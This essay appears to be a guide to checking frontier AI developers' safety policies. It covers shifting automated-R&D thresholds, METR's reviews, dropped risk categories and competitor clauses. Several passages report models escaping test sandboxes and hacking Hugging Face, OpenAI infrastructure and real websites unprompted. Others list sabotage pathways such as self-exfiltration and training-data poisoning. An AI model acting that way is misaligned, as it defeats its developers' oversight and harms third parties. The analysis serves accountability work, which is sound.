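Applying the newer versions requires calculating how much growth counts as doubling the rate of progress. In a footnote, Anthropic supposes that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold "effective scaleup", as if the developer had kept its old algorithms and used nine times the computing power. Doubling the rate fits two normal years of progress into one, so it means growing 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold.

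If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold for the combined increase to reach 81-fold. Algorithms ordinarily improve threefold a year, so that would be three years of progress in one.

Cotra estimates how productive researchers would have to be using a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In this model, the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the speed takes nine times the labour. Doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.4 and overall progress by a factor of about 1.2.

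Under one reading of version 3.0, therefore, Anthropic would cross the threshold when its researchers became twice as productive, and under the other when they became roughly nine times as productive. Anthropic settled on the second, which is probably what it had meant all along, since "AI progress" would be an odd name for productivity. "Clarification" seems a fair word for the change, but a checker who stopped at that word would have missed how much the two readings differed.

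Now take an invented laboratory at the end of a year in which:

- its best model completes 60% of the tasks that take an expert two to eight hours
- the model can do everything an entry-level researcher does but can't replace senior staff
- AI has made researchers four times as productive, so that algorithms have improved 9-fold instead of 3-fold
- a chip shortage has kept the computing power for training at last year's level

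The effective scaleup for the year is 1 × 9 = 9, the same as in a normal year. Without AI it would have been 1 × 3 = 3. We also assume that 9-fold is the fastest pace the laboratory ever sustained without AI.

| Version | Has the laboratory crossed the threshold? |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Yes, if the pass mark is 50% of tasks |
| 2.0 | Yes, because AI is significantly advancing AI development; it has also reached the checkpoint |
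| 2.1 | Yes at the entry level; probably not at the acceleration level |
| 3.0 | Yes if the threshold is about productivity; no if it is about overall progress |
| 3.1 | Unclear, because Anthropic had not yet said whether a constant overall rate could count |
| 3.4 | No |

Under version 3.4, the laboratory meets one of the doubling test's two conditions. Its 9-fold growth equals two years of growth at the 3-fold rate it would have managed without AI. The other condition requires it to double its fastest earlier pace, which would take 81-fold growth. If the chip shortage ended and computing power tripled again, growth would rise to 27-fold, which is 1.5 times that earlier pace and still below the threshold.

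Anthropic adopted the rule on constant progress because it wants to catch the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI faster and faster. If a slowdown elsewhere keeps cancelling out the help from AI, progress may continue at its old pace. The rule is sensible as a definition of self-improvement, but its warning comes late. The invented laboratory's model is equally capable with or without a chip shortage, and a thief with plenty of chips could put a stolen copy to full use. Anthropic concedes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure, and version 2.1 had one.

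Anthropic has also changed the baseline. In version 3.0 it compared progress with the rate from 2018 to 2024. It now uses the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. If typical growth was 9-fold a year but the fastest sustained growth was 16-fold, doubling the rate now means 256-fold growth a year (16 × 16) instead of 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic discusses the threshold in the changelog entries for 3.1 and 3.4 but doesn't mention the new baseline in either.

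### How Anthropic ruled out Opus 4.6

On February 10, 2026, while the 2025 wording was still in force, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4. It added that ruling out the threshold with confidence was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0, which took effect two weeks later, no longer included the entry-level threshold.

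The evidence for the determination was thin. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had saturated, meaning its models scored too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

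The lowest answer on the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". As METR points out, someone who chose it might have thought the chance was close to zero or close to a half. The answers therefore provide very little evidence of how far the models were from a threshold, although Anthropic had promised since version 2.0 to make an affirmative case that they were sufficiently far away.

Five of the 16 people chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which METR thought could bias the results, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's title and opening that it would use the survey to rule the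 next safety level in or out, and in a heading it referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

Anthropic then reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also prepared an updated review without this objection because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

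METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic was therefore probably right about Opus 4.6, but the way it reached that conclusion is a problem. A threshold can become harder to cross without any change in its wording if the developer accepts weaker evidence that a model is below it.

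METR raised another objection that applies to any threshold for full automation. AI could take over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans still chose the direction of research. Progress might then speed up enormously even though AI had not fully automated the work.

### A factor of almost two

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, covering the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The revised threshold in version 3.4 took effect on July 8, one week before that period ended. Anthropic disclosed the change in a subsection near the front of its *Risk Report* (2026).

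Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of that report, found "noticeably less conviction" behind the rating than in February, because the best task-based tests had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

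Anthropic was less sure in private. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the version of the report that METR received, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the figures in this version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and it thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

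Anthropic's footnote uses a baseline of 9-fold growth in a normal year. On that baseline, progress at 1.97 times the normal rate means 76-fold growth in a year, and progress at exactly twice the normal rate means 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. The public sentence may have accurately reported Anthropic's best guess, but it omitted the possibility that mattered most to a reader, that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold.

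In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR called the "early warning threshold". Both findings can be true because an early warning is meant to come before the danger.

It is hard to say whether the July revision affected the outcome. Anthropic's public claim was about how much faster research was than it would be without AI. Before version 3.4, a reader could have argued that a doubling by that measure was enough to meet the threshold. Version 3.4 also required Anthropic to be moving twice as fast as in its best earlier period, which gave it a separate ground for answering no. Anthropic's own estimate on the first, easier measure was just under two, so it could have given the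 same answer under the old wording, though by a narrower margin.

### METR's estimate for October

METR also ran a longer investigation inside Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, the team said it would not have been surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

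Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported this as development running about twice as fast as a year earlier. That summary is accurate enough for a headline but not for checking the threshold, which depends on both the baseline and the range.

Outsiders can examine only the part of the estimate that comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are relative to one another, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

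The choice of models also affects how much acceleration is measured. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the figure was about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model and rose to about 1.9 once METR included recent models that Anthropic had used only internally. Someone who follows only public releases would see less acceleration, and would see it later. METR had further evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

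Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Whether that is right depends on the three conditions in version 3.4.

The doubling condition is the hardest to settle. METR's central estimate is right at the threshold, but its baseline is a particular 19-month period, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it was. If the company had sustained a faster pace earlier, the threshold would be higher than METR's comparison suggests.

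METR thought AI probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but stressed that this was a subjective estimate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the figure. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times research computing power to the power of 0.45. In this model, counting the added computing power brings AI's share below 50%.

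METR had confidently ruled out faster growth in *training* computing power as the explanation, but that doesn't answer Tadepalli's objection, which is about the computing power used for experiments. Even so, the objection doesn't show that Anthropic is below the threshold, because the policy requires only that it be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation. A cause can be substantial at 40%, and METR's higher figure is surely plausible.

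Mowshowitz reads METR as having found no bottleneck that would prevent progress from continuing to accelerate, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The evidence as a whole makes it more likely than not that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by October. The chance that it had done so by July is closer to even.

### The filings for investors

Anthropic's position changed in the documents for its share offering. Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it files a registration statement called an S-1, which must describe the risks to its business. Anthropic had filed one by October 27 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). In early November, Cotra quoted Anthropic as stating in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Later that month, Anthropic treated the threshold as met in its filings, based on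 the progress it expected.

The doubling condition in Anthropic's policy covers progress that the company would "observe or expect", so an expectation is enough to meet it, and Anthropic doesn't have to wait for a full year of 81-fold growth before it acts. The words "or expect" make the threshold stricter, and any future revision that removed them would seriously weaken it.

Meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The clearest consequence is that the next Risk Report needs a full outside review if it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. That report is due by mid-February 2027 under the promise to publish one every three to six months. In 2023, a model that crossed the much lower threshold for autonomous replication would have needed stricter safeguards straight away.

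The filings also show why a checker should read what a company tells investors. A developer has reasons not to declare that it has crossed a threshold, but it has legal reasons not to understate a risk when addressing people who are buying its shares.

### A weapons threshold that moved sideways

Some revisions make a threshold easier to cross in one respect and harder in another. In version 2.1, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" working on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In version 3.3, it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

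The threshold now concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses it if the team could use the model to develop and deploy a novel weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, when in a world with only the best AI models of 2023 the team would have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

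The 2025 wording is stricter than the current wording for some models and looser for others. A hypothetical model might save a state weapons programme a year of laboratory work but be unable to replace its top specialists. It would plausibly cross the 2025 threshold but not the current one. Another might let a team of recent graduates manage without a specialist but be of little use to a state that already employs several. That model would cross the current threshold but perhaps not the 2025 one.

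The fixed comparison with 2023 is an improvement. Without it, a developer could compare each new model with last year's, find only a small increase in danger every time, and never reach the threshold. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 guards against the same problem.

The safeguards have more clearly been weakened. Anthropic said the 2025 threshold would require safeguards beyond ASL-3. Under the current policy, it promises protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of use, and policy recommendations for governments. The higher standard, which would probably include security against very capable attackers, is now a recommendation for the industry.

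### OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks

In August 2026, as its next major model, Astra, neared the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

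The consequence of reaching Critical is one of the firmest in any framework, because the duty to have safeguards begins during development. OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would be sufficient for Critical, and it promised to halt further development until it had specified them.

OpenAI kept using the 2025 framework after the announcement and paused some training that summer. No replacement had appeared on its safety page by November 10.

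The timing looks bad, because a company that rewrites a threshold just as its model approaches it can avoid what crossing it would have required. But the 2025 framework didn't specify the safeguards needed to continue developing a Critical model. If OpenAI wanted to continue, it had to specify them first, and a new framework would be a natural place to do it.

When the new text appears, a checker should first see whether each of the two descriptions of a Critical model still triggers a halt. If both do, and OpenAI has added detailed safeguards that would allow development to resume, it will have completed the old promise. If OpenAI has instead raised the level of ability in the descriptions, or replaced the halt with a general duty to argue that training is safe, it will have weakened the promise. Until the new text appears, the 2025 text applies, and OpenAI would have to halt development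 of any model it found to be Critical.

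## Checking which risks have been dropped

A developer can avoid having to redefine a threshold by removing the risk from its list. The promise to apply safeguards stays in the framework, but test results on that risk can no longer trigger it.

To find dropped risks, a checker writes down every risk in the old version, including any in footnotes or lists of things "under assessment", and notes beside each what the new version has in its place. If a risk is missing, the checker looks for whether it was moved to another policy or a research programme, or dropped altogether, and whether the developer gave a reason. It also helps to note what the developer had promised to do about the risk, because removing a threshold that could block a release weakens a policy more than removing a promise to monitor a risk.

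Headings are a poor guide to which risks a document covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet new laws, has a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, but the levels of danger under it cover only biological and chemical threats.

The table applies the check to five developers. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI run to December 2025.

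| Developer | Risk | Change | Where it went, and the reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Radiological and nuclear weapons | Removed, Feb 2026 | Nowhere stated; no reason |
| Anthropic | Cyber operations (under assessment, never a formal category) | Removed, Feb 2026 | Nowhere stated; no reason |
| Anthropic | High-stakes sabotage by a model | Added, Feb 2026 | New category |
| OpenAI | Persuasion | Removed, Apr 2025 | Rules for models and customers, and misuse investigations; outside the definition of severe harm |
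| OpenAI | Unknown risks | Removed, Apr 2025 | General reviews of the categories; no reason |
| OpenAI | Nuclear and radiological | Demoted, Apr 2025 | Research category; hard to study without classified information |
| OpenAI | Autonomy, apart from self-improvement | Demoted, Apr 2025 | Research categories; threat models not mature enough |
| OpenAI | Deliberate underperformance on tests; undermining safeguards | Added, Apr 2025 | New research categories |
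| Google DeepMind | Autonomy (gaining resources and running copies of itself) | Removed, Feb 2025 | No direct replacement; not among the changes Google announced |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, radiological and nuclear | Added, Feb 2025 | Joined the existing biological category |
| Google DeepMind | Deceptive alignment | Added, Feb 2025 | New section |
| Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation | Added, Sept 2025 | New threshold |
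| Google | Weapons and surveillance (AI Principles) | Removed, Feb 2025 | General aim of respecting international law; global competition and national security |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | No change | |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | No change | |

Meta has dropped no risks, but that isn't much of an achievement because it never listed persuasion or loss of control. Counting only removals would penalise developers that started with longer lists.

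### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

In December 2023 OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. Its Critical level for persuasion, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described a model whose content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. By April 2025 OpenAI's recent models had risen to "medium" on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Medium was the highest level at which the 2023 rules still allowed a release. OpenAI then removed persuasion from the categories of risk it tracked.

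Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk has to meet five criteria before the company will track it:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: thousands of people could die or suffer serious injuries, or the economic damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars.
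- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way of putting it right.

OpenAI adds that Meta's framework partly informed the list. The company says persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and refers to its definition of severe harm, but doesn't go through the criteria one by one.

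The new definition can't fully explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion. In 2023 OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of "many individuals". Changing "many" to "thousands" narrows this a little, but the dollar figure is the same, and persuasion was on the list under the earlier definition. Either OpenAI changed its mind about how much harm persuasion could do, or one of the other criteria excluded it.

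Persuasion seems unlikely to have failed the "measurable" criterion, because OpenAI had been measuring it well enough to score its models. It more likely failed "instantaneous or irremediable", because false beliefs usually spread slowly and people can in principle correct them. Mowshowitz objects that a model good enough at persuasion could leave people with no wish to undo what it had done. OpenAI also applied this criterion more loosely to AI self-improvement, which it kept partly because that risk is "potentially irremediable". Persuasion could plausibly have met the same looser standard, since an election swung by propaganda would be hard to rerun.

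OpenAI now handles persuasion through its Model Spec (its document on how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It argues that many of the problems persuasion causes need society-wide solutions, such as labels showing where an image came from. An AI safety researcher interviewed anonymously for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) thought this reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer risk than help with a chemical weapon.

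This argument has some merit. An influence operation can consist of thousands of messages that each look harmless, so OpenAI may learn more from watching how people use a model than from testing it beforehand. But it could do both, as it does for biological weapons. Another difference is that a ban on political campaigning binds OpenAI's customers, whereas the old category barred OpenAI itself from releasing a model whose risk remained above medium.

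Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that makes tools against AI-manipulated content, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception while models were getting more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, pointed to the danger for children and for people in authoritarian states. OpenAI could answer Radsch that its framework covers only very large-scale harm, though that answer is more convincing for children than for people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about risks losing priority just as AI systems get closer to posing them. Her worry is harder to answer, because persuasion had already reached the medium risk level.

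Five months later, on September 22, 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework. A model crosses it if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Google decides what counts as "substantially", so the threshold is far from exact. Still, Google DeepMind was in much the same position as OpenAI and had concluded that it could write one.

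OpenAI restored persuasion to its published texts in May 2026 under the name harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. The Frontier Governance Framework lists it beside cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to assess the same four risks. The framework also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

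OpenAI sets three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and says it estimates the severity and probability of harm only for those three. It makes a general promise not to release a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, but doesn't say what level of manipulation would be unacceptable. A checker should therefore record persuasion as back on the list but without the threshold it had in 2023.

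### Risks that became research topics

OpenAI demoted some risks to what it calls Research Categories instead of removing them. For these, it promises to develop threat models, work on ways to measure the abilities involved, and share summaries of its findings "where feasible", but it sets no High or Critical thresholds. Checking a year later what the research has produced would show whether the demotion was a reasonable interim step or a way of dropping the risks.

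OpenAI has made some progress on autonomy. In 2025 it split its old autonomy category in three. It kept tracking self-improvement, but made long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) and autonomous replication research categories, saying that their threat models weren't mature enough. By May 2026 it had written three tiers for loss of control. At the top tier, a model outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can evade human control in ways that monitoring can't reliably detect. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory too, apart from the parts on self-improvement, but an outsider can at least compare a model with them.

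The status of nuclear and radiological risks has barely changed since OpenAI demoted them. OpenAI gave good reasons for the demotion. Building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI also said that it trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and tests whether they do. Thirteen months later it gave the same explanation in almost the same words and promised to "continue to research and develop threat models". But OpenAI could give this explanation every year, because the information will stay classified.

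One of the 2023 framework's five main elements was also a continual search for kinds of catastrophic risk not yet on its list. The 2025 text has no such process, and its change log doesn't include the removal. For finding new risks, the 2025 text keeps only a broad assessment of possible risks and a promise to review the tracked categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information".

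The new criteria make it harder for unfamiliar risks to qualify for tracking, because OpenAI must first be able to trace a path to severe harm and build a test for the risk. A risk that nobody understands yet meets neither condition. Mowshowitz similarly complains that OpenAI now plans to deal with unknown risks by revising the framework once they become known.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 partly supports this. That summer, its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI explained afterward that it had concentrated its monitoring on the kinds of work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how it then widened the coverage. Hacking was already a tracked risk, not an unknown category, so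 the 2023 process might not have helped. But the incident shows that a developer can track the right risk and still misjudge where it will occur.

### What Anthropic left out in 2026

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its list, along with the references to cyber operations. GovAI found no explanation for either change in the new text. It suggests that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which is a reasonable guess.

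The two removals differ in seriousness. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for help to state weapons programmes included nuclear weapons, and reaching it called for stronger safeguards. A model that sped up a state's nuclear programme but was useless for biology would have reached that threshold. Since February 2026, no weapons threshold in the policy would apply to such a model.

Anthropic never set a threshold for cyber operations. It had listed them as an ability under "active assessment" and said that it would test its models for them, before or after release, and record notable results. It therefore dropped a promise to investigate, which might have led to a threshold, rather than a threshold itself.

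Anthropic also split its chemical and biological category into novel and non-novel weapons and added high-stakes sabotage to the risks it covers. GovAI describes high-stakes sabotage as the risk that a model with wide access to sensitive assets could manipulate how later systems are trained or deployed. If a model reaches the sabotage threshold, Anthropic must describe the model's abilities and the company's monitoring. This is mostly a duty to disclose, but outsiders have almost no other way to see this danger.

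Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report divides the threat into eight pathways, including a model planting hidden weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of future models, and copying itself outside the company. These pathways include some of what "cyber operations" used to cover, because they apply when the model hacks for its own ends, but the policy has no equivalent category for a criminal who uses the model to attack a hospital.

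Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the new category too narrow in another way, because it covers intentional harm but not sloppy code or honest mistakes. On Mowshowitz's reading, much of the damage in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was a by-product of models pursuing something else. The criticism is fair, but Anthropic had no sabotage threshold before and added this one without being forced to.

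### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon drone project. The principles listed applications of AI that Google would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. They were not a safety framework and had no thresholds or tests.

Google deleted the list on February 4, 2025. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the executives who announced the new principles, described a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other things.

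This is a fairly clear reason to do more defence work, but a much weaker reason to drop the promise about surveillance. That promise ruled out only surveillance that breaks international norms, which a company hoping to help democracies lead should not want to do anyway.

Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and due diligence in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The old list had ruled out technologies whose purpose contravened those same principles, so Google has turned a prohibition into an aim. An outsider could have shown a breach of the old pledge with a single contract for an AI weapon, but would now have to argue that Google's oversight of that contract was not good enough.

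### Evidence since the removals

Later research on persuasion weakens one possible defence of OpenAI's decision but not another. Researchers at Cornell and MIT had already found that conversations with a chatbot could get people to question conspiracy theories, which, as Goldman and Kahn point out, is not a dangerous use. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

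Experiments on that scale are strong evidence that persuasion can be measured. The finding about training also suggests that a developer could learn something about a model's persuasiveness before release, since it controls the training. But the experiments measured changes in what people told researchers they believed. They didn't show thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so OpenAI can still say that persuasion falls short of its definition of severe harm. The evidence supports at least making persuasion a research category. OpenAI gave nuclear weapons that status while admitting that it could not fully study them.

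The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first time it had put any model at that level. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models in an internal cybersecurity test, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

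Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 runs of an evaluation, and that in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only when it reviewed old records after the news from OpenAI.

Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyber out of its core threats "even now", though he understands the argument that cyberattacks, however damaging, rarely cause a catastrophe by themselves. OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a good reply to that argument. A model that combines hacking with long-range autonomy could get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, and OpenAI would then lose some of its ability to track and reduce every other risk. On this view, cyber belongs on the list even if no cyberattack ever kills thousands of people.

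Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has contained no promise on cyber misuse that anyone could hold the company to. Anthropic may well be careful about cyber in practice, and Mowshowitz thinks both companies have so far made what look like good decisions about which models to release. Restoring the old promise to test for cyber misuse and record the results would place little burden on the company, since it would not set a threshold or block any release.

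## Reading the clauses that depend on competitors

A competitor clause lets a developer lower its safety requirements because of how a competitor behaves, or makes a requirement apply only if competitors accept something similar.

The usual justification for these clauses is marginal risk, the risk one developer adds to what other developers' models already cause. If a competitor has released a model that helps people make a biological weapon, a second model with the same ability may add little danger. But every developer can make this argument by pointing to the others. If six companies each release a model that adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, each can truthfully say that its share is small compared with the other five's combined, but the total is still about six points.

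A checker should ask what triggers the clause, who decides that the trigger has occurred, whether the developer has to announce it, and how far the developer may then lower its requirements. The checker should also ask what the developer must do when it doesn't know what its competitors are doing, since companies keep much of their safety work secret.

These clauses are easy to miss. Anthropic kept one in a footnote for over a year. OpenAI has one under the heading "Marginal risk" and another in a list of things its safety advisers consider. A search for "competitor" would find none of the three, so it helps to search for "another", "marginal", "baseline" and "industry" as well.

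### How Anthropic's exception grew

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it could "envisage a substantial loosening" of its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a case where a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI would help to prevent the catastrophe. An ordinary commercial competitor would not have come close to fitting this description. Anthropic also promised to act only in consultation with governments and to present its case publicly as far as possible.

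The same policy rejected the argument from marginal risk. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would judge its models against a world without other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

According to GovAI, the exception became much broader in version 2.0, released in October 2024. Under the new footnote, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in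 asking the US government to act.

Anthropic could now use the exception based on a forecast about a competitor, whereas before it had needed a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. It also set no lower limit on its safeguards. In the changelog for version 2.0, Anthropic doesn't mention the new footnote and describes itself as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

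In version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic replaced the footnote with an appendix covering three situations:

- Anthropic is in the lead. It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to get one. Anthropic will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will delay development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
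- Competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay until it can.
- A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for about the same cost or less. Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

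The third promise can only raise Anthropic's standards, and GovAI reasonably calls it a valuable addition. The old footnote was about a situation in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. The appendix omits that situation, so Anthropic doesn't promise any delay in it.

The first situation would be hard to establish. A model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research counts as highly capable, but Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic may rarely have that evidence, because developers can use their newest models internally without announcing them. Without it, this promise to delay doesn't apply.

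The appendix would also create a problem if the whole industry copied it. Developers would have to keep up with one another if they all had strong safeguards, but if they all had weak ones, none would have to delay and all would still be keeping their commitments.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It may lower the safeguards it requires for one type of risk, such as cyberattacks, if it meets four conditions:

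- It has rigorously confirmed that another developer has built or released a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards.
- It judges that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and shares information to support this.

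This clause is better than Anthropic's footnote because OpenAI has to confirm that something has happened and then announce its response. But the lower limit is less reassuring than it looks because it falls with the competitor's standards. If the competitor has no safeguards, a single filter would be enough to meet it. Most of the protection then has to come from the second condition, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

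The announcement on OpenAI's website describes the clause as applying when a competitor "releases" a high-risk system. Under the framework itself, the competitor only has to develop one, which outsiders would find much harder to verify.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using this clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a release's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from dangerous models that other companies have already released. The four conditions don't apply to this judgement, so the group could find a modest safeguard sufficient because a competitor's model already offers the same dangerous help, and OpenAI wouldn't have to announce that it had lowered anything. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where necessary, so a checker should look there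 for any mention of other companies' models.

| | Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | Anthropic 2.0 (2024) | OpenAI 2 (2025) | Anthropic 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe | A developer at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | A developer with a High or Critical system and no comparable safeguards | Nothing; Anthropic owes a delay only if it has a clear lead or all close competitors are careful |
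| Who decides | The board, after consulting the Trust and governments | Probably the board, since the footnote belongs to the rule on policy changes | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
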